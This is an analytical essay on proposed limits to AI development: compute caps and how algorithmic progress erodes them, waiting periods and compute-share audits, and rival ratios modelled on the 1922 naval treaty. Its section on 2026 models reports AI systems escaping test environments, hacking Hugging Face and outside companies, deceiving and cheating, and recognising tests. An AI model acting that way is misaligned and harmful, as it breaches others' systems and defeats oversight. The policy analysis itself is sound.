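The researchers also considered someone worried about job losses, who might want a cap so low that nobody ever trained a better model than those already in use. MIRI's main concern is ASI, which it hopes is some way beyond the current frontier. But because it does not know how far, it recommends keeping new models below the frontier. The two fears therefore lead to roughly the same cap, so MIRI's number reflects its uncertainty at least as much as the danger it fears.

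### Other numbers and the reasoning behind them

After MIRI published its proposals, a reader objected online that the limits on small clusters were too strict. The reader argued that the largest training runs at the time had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and that a hidden cluster of 16 H100s, running at half speed, would need almost 2,000 years to match them. The reader suggested assuming that training methods could become ten times more efficient and setting the limit so that a cheater would still need about 50 years to match those runs, which would permit clusters of about 64 H100s. MIRI replied that the disagreement came mostly from the starting point, since the reader treated the largest existing run as safe, while MIRI allows only a five-hundredth as much compute.

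An earlier treaty draft uses the same number. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning models above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. Governments would have to rehearse stopping a training run before it crossed the limit or immediately afterwards. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous systems with less compute. Human-level AI would be illegal whatever its training compute, until an international agency had compelling evidence that the agency could build such systems safely.

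*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals made since 2023. Robert Trager and colleagues would start regulation at 10^24 FLOP and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. Under Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23, and nobody could above 2.5 × 10^25. The levels are hard to compare because their consequences differ so much. A model above 10^24 would face oversight under Trager's proposal but be prohibited under Miotti's.

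Scholefield and colleagues choose no number for their own conditional treaty. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. Developers could exceed it if they allowed audits of their models, security and management. If they couldn't convince the institutes that a model posed no unacceptable risk, the government would have to pause its development. The number matters less under this approach because a threshold that is too low leads to unnecessary audits but doesn't ban anything.

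The audits would then have to serve the purpose that the cap serves in MIRI's draft. Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. According to Common Dreams, Westover and Sheffield similarly argue that Dario Amodei's proposals to regulate models one by one will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They also argue that companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. Anyone who agrees with them has a reason to prefer a fixed cap, even a badly chosen one.

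On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which they introduced in both chambers later that month. It combines a permanent ban based on what a system can do with a temporary pause based on compute. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release a new one. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison.

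The definition in the permanent ban has already changed. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The difference matters because some people in the industry believe that the lower bar, matching human performance, is within reach. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor enforcing the wider definition might have to cite Brockman's remark as evidence.

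MIRI's draft treaty avoids much of this argument. Governments would presume that anyone who trained a model above the limits without authorisation was trying to build ASI, so an inspector would only have to prove how much compute was used.

| Proposal | Year | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | Regulation |
| | | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Bilge | 2023 | 10^23 FLOP | Only a joint laboratory may develop models |
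| | | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Ban |
| Trager and colleagues | 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | Regulation |
| PauseAI | 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Regulation |
| MIRI | 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| | | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Sanders and Casar | 2026 | 10^25 operations | Pause until a new department sets rules |

### How a fixed cap loosens

The years in the table matter because a FLOP buys more capability every year. Suppose that better methods and data divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year. A developer that trains at the cap t years after signing gets a model that would originally have needed

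effective compute = cap × g^t

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of g = 3, and MIRI adds that newer data seem to show a much faster trend. After two years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow 9 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute if g is 3, and 3.6 × 10^25 if g is 6, twice the estimate. To hold effective compute constant, the parties would have to divide the cap by g every year.

| Years after signing | Fixed 10^24 cap is worth, g = 3 | Fixed 10^24 cap is worth, g = 6 | Cap that holds effective compute constant, g = 3 | Cap that holds effective compute constant, g = 6 |
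|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

Miotti and MIRI published the same 10^24 ban two years apart, so MIRI's was about nine times looser at g = 3. It would have had to start at about 1.1 × 10^23 to be as strict as Miotti's.

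The formula also shows how long a safety margin lasts. If a dangerous system needs M times as much compute as the cap allows, methods will have used up the margin after

t = ln M / ln g

years. A hundredfold margin lasts about 4.2 years at g = 3 and 2.6 years at g = 6. The tenfold allowance that the online reader suggested would last about two years at g = 3, far short of the 50 years it was supposed to cover. His calculation works only if research almost stops.

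These figures are less precise than they look. The rate g averages past improvements, some of which arrived suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at g = 3. The formula also treats capability as a result of training compute, and leaves out gains from letting a finished model reason for longer.

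Frequent reviews help a little. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. At g = 3, a cap loosens by about 20% in two months but threefold between annual meetings. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore restore the looser cap by withholding its approval.

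The parties could instead write into the treaty an annual cut that takes effect unless they all agree to stop it. They would first have to agree on g. After three years, the cap at g = 6 would be one-eighth of the cap at g = 3.

Earlier arms control had less of this problem. MIRI's researchers cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical cap. A 150-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1990 as in 1974, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model each year, so negotiators would have to keep revisiting the compute limit.

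The cap also cannot fall forever. At g = 3, a cap that started at 10^24 would reach 10^22, MIRI's line for protecting hobbyists, after 4.2 years. The band in which developers may train with approval would then have disappeared. After five years at g = 6, the cap would be 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about a day and a half at full speed. Scher and colleagues doubt governments could monitor ordinary computers at that level and say it would be wrong to do so.

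### What a ban on algorithm research adds

To stop the methods from improving, MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and research on training across many small sites, which would help people avoid inspectors. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

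Scher and colleagues describe three ways that algorithmic progress could weaken a cap on compute. Steady progress would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to watch by a factor of three every year. A sudden advance like the transformer could use up years of margin with little warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need, and a FLOP cap would do little about that.

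In terms of the formula, the ban is meant to bring g close to 1, and it would have to work very well. Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last decades. For a hundredfold margin to last 25 years, g could be no higher than about 1.2. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the ban would have to remove about five-sixths of the usual progress if g would otherwise have been 3, and about nine-tenths if it would have been 6. If the ban only lowered g from 3 to 1.5, the margin would last about 11 years.

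It is uncertain whether a ban could achieve this. Inspectors would check that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, which might reveal that someone had discovered new ones. But they would not see small experiments, which produce many useful innovations, according to evidence Scher cites. To detect these, the draft would have governments interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. It would also punish people for work that is now a normal part of computer science. The paper concedes that restricting research is usually a bad idea but says it sees no alternative.

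### What the models of 2026 do to the anchor

MIRI chose its number in 2025, when its researchers thought that the best models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. That judgement is harder to make after the events of 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in late July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed one in which a model hacked another company.

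These incidents show models breaking into real organisations without anyone intending it, so a regulator could no longer describe the whole frontier as harmless. At Meta, a mistake in the test setup had given the model internet access. The incidents do not show that any model could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is the danger MIRI's treaty is about.

MIRI's anchor also depended on what finished models could do for AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of ASI much merely by being used. They said that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. METR has since found that models are improving rapidly at AI research. Under the draft, every model that exists when the treaty starts may stay in use,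 and its owner may train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP. A treaty signed now would therefore leave the models of 2026 in use, and the training cap would not stop them from helping to design better algorithms.

In 2025, MIRI's cap was about 500 times smaller than the largest training runs. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than 100 times the cap. If their methods spread and research continued, a developer training at the cap could match them within about 4.2 years at g = 3, or 2.6 years at g = 6.

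Negotiators could draw opposite lessons from this. Those who reason like MIRI would lower the cap, because the frontier looks closer to danger and each FLOP produces more capability. Those who reason like the online reader would raise it, because the models of 2026 have not caused a catastrophe either. But the second argument will support a higher cap every year until a model causes a catastrophe.

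### The case against a low cap

The most direct drawback of a limit is losing what better models would have done. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) opposed it for this reason. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity, and lower costs for American families. MIRI partly agrees, saying that a cap set too low would leave a huge amount of value unused.

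MIRI's exemptions and its rule on existing models would preserve some of these benefits. Hospitals could keep using today's systems, and developers could seek approval for specialised ones. But some of the most impressive results of 2026, including solutions to open problems in mathematics, came from general-purpose models that developers probably trained with much more than 10^24 FLOP. Had MIRI's treaty taken effect in late 2025, it would have prevented most of this work without anyone knowing what had been lost.

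Whether these losses are worth accepting depends on the probability and size of the disaster that the cap would prevent. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than losing ten years of better AI, a ten-year cap is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, so a cap that removed even a small part of that risk would be worthwhile. Someone who considers the risk negligible would reject any cap that caused noticeable losses.

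Critics can also accept the 10% but doubt that the cap would reduce it. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. This is a serious weakness of the Sanders and Casar bill, which would bind developers in one country, although it would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

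Amodei thinks a pause could make matters worse. In his November essay, as Common Dreams reported, he called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the concern about rivals does not depend on who raises it. A low cap makes that concern more pressing, because a rival needs less hidden compute to get ahead of everyone who complies.

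MIRI's best reply is that governments can later raise a cap that is too low, but may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous system. This argument holds only if the cap is easy to raise. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to raise it, and either could refuse if it expected the other to gain more.

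## Limiting speed instead of level

A fixed cap depends on a guess about how much compute a dangerous system needs. A speed limit depends instead on the judgement that people need time to understand and secure each generation of models, and that new generations now arrive too quickly for this. Negotiators therefore don't seem to need to say where the danger begins. But a speed limit only delays a dangerous system, so its value depends on how long the delay is and how people use it.

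In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he now favours slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers could now use the extra time. He thinks even a year or two more before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He calls this approach pacing, and says it does not mean halting training.

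Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

### The measured pace

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. According to the long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since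 October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's researchers attribute about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though they call that number very uncertain. For now the models mostly assist human researchers, but if better models speed up the development of their successors, progress could keep accelerating without any extra chips. METR saw no major obstacle to this in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

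The doubling is uncertain. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Publishing some of the best evidence for a speed limit could therefore help a competitor get around one.

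People who see only released models will also tend to underestimate the speed. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

### Waiting periods

One way to slow this feedback is to make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

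Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on future ones, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The rule restricts only that use, so the company's safety researchers could have a better assistant during those days than their colleagues who build models.

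Suppose a company takes four months to build each model with the help of the previous one, so it produces three generations a year. A law then makes it wait three months before using a new model for research. If research stopped during the wait, each generation would take seven months, and the company would produce about 1.7 generations a year.

But research would not stop, because staff could keep using the older model. Let s be the speed of research with the older model as a share of its speed with the newer one. During a wait of w months, the company still completes w × s months' worth of work, so each generation takes

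T = 4 + w × (1 − s) months

| Speed with the older model (s) | Generations a year, 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (research stops) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 (new model is no help) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

METR's finding gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. If research became twice as fast over a year with three generations, and AI caused all of the change, each generation made research about 1.26 times as fast. Research with the older model would then run at about 79% of its speed with the newer one. A 90-day wait would reduce output to 2.6 generations a year, a cut of 13%, compared with 43% if research stopped during the wait. But if each new model tripled the speed of research, s would be a third and the company would produce two generations a year. So a waiting period does little while AI is an assistant,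 and more as AI takes over the research.

Real companies also overlap their projects. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, a 90-day wait would not necessarily make new models less frequent, but researchers would be working with a model two or three versions behind the newest.

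The AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might unfold, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If a company kept to 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Amodei's wording would not cover all of them, so a company might avoid the wait through a series of upgrades, each too small to count.

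Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring work and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number does not show how serious the issues were. A delay can leave a company better prepared for powerful models even if it hardly changes when they arrive.

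### Moving compute away from research

A company could obey a waiting period and still devote most of its chips to research. Dean and Larsen would limit that share directly. In their example, cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute lets the share serving customers rise from 19% to 51%. If customers want the extra capacity, the company can earn money from it, which should make the cut easier to accept than one that left chips idle.

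Cutting the share of a company's compute used for research from 66% to 20% initially removes about 70% of its research compute. But if the company doubles its chips every year, its research compute will return to the original level after about 1.7 years. To prevent this, regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the number of chip-hours.

Dean and Larsen count the compute used to run AI assistants as capabilities compute when the assistants are helping to build more capable models. METR's finding that extra training compute did not cause the acceleration therefore doesn't necessarily mean that this method has the wrong target. Dean and Larsen also count compute for safety work that makes models more capable, and for conversations with customers if the company trains on them. Those conversations account for 2 percentage points of the 66%.

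An auditor would start checking the figures with the company's logs. The entry for each research job would list the hours, the data, the job's owner, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, so that the auditor could trace work that agents started. If a customer's contract forbids the company to keep conversations, the auditor would see the account and the amount of text but not the content. The company would separately estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

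The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects it had classed as harmless, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute were capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the hidden share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%, although repeated samples would soon raise it. This works only if the descriptions are honest enough for readers to recognise the research.

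Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the figures where misreporting carries a penalty. They would begin with the safety framework that California requires, and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible. Even then, executives could lie, or staff could deceive their own leaders. Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will use outside compute that does not appear in the logs, or label capabilities research as something harmless. Either could happen without a deliberate lie if employees under pressure kept resolving doubtful cases in the company's favour.

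How much their estimated 6% error matters depends on the size of the limit. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, a reported 20% could really be 26%. With a 20% limit, that would be nearly a third more research than allowed, but still far below 66%. With a 5% limit, the same error would allow more than twice the permitted research.

The same logs could help to enforce a waiting period. They would record which model was used each time someone inside the company used one, so an auditor could look for research jobs that used a model before the period ended.

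### A legal limit on growth

Congress is now considering a more general power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the first US bill to deal directly with pacing. The discussion draft, from Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

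The provision covers both approaches above, since compute and the use of new models are inputs to development. It also allows the more ambitious option of limiting growth in capabilities themselves. Unlike a cap on compute, such a limit would not loosen as methods improved, but regulators would have to measure the growth.

A speed limit could be set at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace of the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared. If Anthropic was also improving at that pace before October 2025, METR's estimate implies that it now gains about 27 points a year, with a confidence interval of 21 to 39. Under this limit, a developer with three generations a year could gain less than 5 points with each, while Epoch AI's public index and Anthropic's internal version differ by about 2 points on OpenAI's o3. A regulator could probably show that a company was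 improving at twice the permitted rate, but would struggle to prove that it was exceeding the rate by 20%.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most measures would start only after 18 months. If METR is right and the pace does not change, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it previously made in about three years. The bill has only one Republican sponsor so far, and President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of "negative forces", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

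### How anyone picks 60 days or 20%

Amodei offered 60 to 90 days as an opening figure for an agency to adjust, and Dean and Larsen's 20% is an illustration. A regulator could try to derive a number from the time that safety work needs. Models that are 30 points below a dangerous score would reach it in 1.1 years if they gained 27 points a year, and in 2.1 years if they gained 14. If researchers needed five years, growth would have to fall to 6 points a year.

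But nobody knows how large the gap is or how long the safety work will take. Choosing a speed limit therefore still requires a guess about where danger begins, which such a limit seemed to avoid.

The length of the wait could also be based on how long it takes to check a model. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which falls within Amodei's 60 to 90 days. A wait of that length might let outsiders do one serious review before the company used a new model in its research, and let the company act on the findings. Fourteen days would allow a much quicker review.

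The same number is harder to justify by the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait delays the full automation of AI research by about as long as the wait itself. If that held for longer waits, gaining a year would take a wait of roughly a year, unless other measures also slowed development.

### Whether slowing buys enough time

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants them to be longer. His main objection to Amodei's plan is that it relies mostly on slowing American companies. He and his colleagues believe developers need many years of slowdown before they know with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. The United States cannot slow down alone for that long without losing its lead over China, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary.

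They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government tried to slow China down.

The two sides disagree about how hard the safety problem is and set different standards. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project wants high confidence before anyone builds AI that could threaten human existence. A two-month delay is useful progress by Amodei's standard, but does almost nothing if the safety work will take ten years.

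Extra time also helps only if someone acts on what they learn. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. About half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, and the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A company that holds a model back gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

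Companies could try to slow down together, but Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Elon Musk supported the September essay but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not stop the feedback that METR measured, because the models that contributed most to it were already unreleased.

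### The case against slowing at all

The main drawback of slowing down, as with a low cap, is losing what better models would have done. Amodei himself stresses this loss. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, many more people would die because of a year's delay. 80,000 Hours replies that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown and are far from making full use of them, though some cures may need better models.

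The downside of a delay grows with its length, so it is a strong argument against the many years that Lifland wants but a weak one against a 14-day wait.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that pacing cannot work because nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers it to a pause. This problem is greatest for limits on capability growth. A waiting period depends instead on a date and a record of which model each team used, although someone must still decide whether a model is new enough to trigger it.

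Trump expects a slowdown to cost the United States its lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump responded to the September essay by saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, by contrast, described the same essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

Two of Amodei's reasons against a complete pause, the race with authoritarian states and the benefits of AI, also count against a long slowdown, so his position depends on a year or two being enough. His third reason is that companies can build AI safely, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

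thezvi finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. He also points out that the fear of authoritarian states applies to a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, China included. If Amodei would still refuse, his case would rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety, and the race with China would no longer be a reason.

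## Setting limits relative to a rival

A government may refuse any limit unless its rival accepts one too, and the two must then settle how their limits compare. MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China the same ceiling. Two parties could also agree on a fixed ratio, which usually means writing something close to the existing balance into law. Without any agreement, the country that is ahead could slow down by itself until its lead runs out. The balance between the parties determines the size of all these limits, so negotiators don't need to know how much compute a dangerous system requires. They do need to know who is ahead and by how much, and whether the party behind will accept staying behind.

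### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all planning large new fleets that their taxpayers did not want to pay for. At a Washington conference in November 1921, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and a ratio for the tonnage each navy could keep. Five powers signed the treaty in February 1922. To comply, the three largest navies gave up 70 capital ships, built or planned (30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese).

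| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | What the number meant to its government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | No costly race with the United States, but too few ships for strong fleets in the North Sea, the Mediterranean and the Far East at once |
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | Equality with the largest navy in the world |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | Less than its planners wanted, but local superiority in the western Pacific |
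| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | Half of what it had asked for, with submarines left unlimited |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | Equality with France |

Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. They expected to fight the US Pacific fleet first and the Atlantic fleet afterwards. If the Americans had ten ships, split evenly between the oceans, a Japanese fleet of seven would enter the first battle with a 7 to 5 advantage and, the planners hoped, survive in good enough shape to win the second battle. With six, the advantage would be only 6 to 5. The planners also assumed that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength to win. The whole American navy would have 1.43 times the strength of a Japanese navy at 70%, which was too little by that rule, and 1.67 times at 60%, which was enough.

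Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, accepted 60% anyway. The American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's, and he expected an unrestricted race to leave Japan with a ratio worse than 60%. Britain and the United States also promised not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the Pacific, so an American fleet would have to fight far from its dockyards. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew the delegation would settle for 60%, which gave Hughes little reason to offer more.

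The limits on capital ships largely held for more than a decade, but the competition moved to cruisers. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at eight inches but did not cap their number, and every major navy began building ships of exactly that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equal tonnage in submarines, but 60% in heavy cruisers.

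By then many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation. Katō Kanji, who had opposed it as a naval adviser in Washington, led a group that wanted equality. In November 1930 a nationalist fatally wounded the prime minister whose government had signed the London treaty. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then asked for an equal ceiling and walked out of the next conference when the other powers refused. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the treaty's maximum size.

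Germany, which was outside the treaty, also weakened it. In 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany build a fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage. France felt threatened by German rearmament, and when Britain objected to French battleships that exceeded the limits, the French government cited this agreement.

### Equal ceilings and ratios for AI

By Katō Tomosaburō's reasoning, the weaker party should accept any ratio that gives it more than it expects to have without a treaty. The AI balance is far more lopsided than the naval one was. According to an estimate that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, used in December 2026, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. A treaty that froze this balance would allow China about 6% of the American total. If China's stock stayed the same, the American laboratories would have to give up about 90%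 of their compute to reach the naval ratio of 5 to 3.

Beijing probably expects to do better than 6% without a treaty. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, as Huawei and Cambricon take most of the rest. In the same report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says China has grown more confident in its ability to make its own chips. The market shares overstate China's progress, because foreign suppliers can lose share by being kept out of the market. The shares also don't show whether China's total stock of chips is catching up. But each government's expectations matter more here than whether they are accurate. If Beijing expects its chip industry to close the gap, and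 Washington expects AI research by AI to widen it, both will prefer waiting to any ratio on offer.

Capability limits tend to make rivals equal. If the United States and China agreed to build nothing better than today's best model, the American companies would stop there and the Chinese ones would catch up some months later. A treaty that preserved the American lead in capability would have to require China to keep its models worse, and it is hard to imagine any government signing that. A deal could set the same ceiling on every training run or model but allow the United States more chips. American companies could then serve more customers, while Chinese models could be as good as American ones. Washington would still have to give up its lead at the frontier, which Trump and Amodei both want to keep.

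The naval case is a poor guide to how much security a given ratio would provide in AI, for two reasons. Japan could hope to defend itself with 60% of the American tonnage because the American fleet had to cross an ocean. Distance does not protect a country from a cyberattack, so the weaker party in AI would need a larger share to be equally safe. Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American ones, and Japan had no comparable way to build battleships.

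### Slowing by no more than the lead

In his September essay, Amodei argues that without an agreement, American companies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slow down by more, those projects will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes the passage.

Suppose that the lead is L months and that American progress slows to a fraction v of its normal speed while China's continues unchanged. The lead then runs out after

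t = L / (1 − v) months

With a lead of seven months, American companies could work at half speed for 14 months or at 80% of their normal speed for 35 months. Either way, they would end up seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. The lead therefore fixes the total delay, and the companies can choose only how to spread it out.

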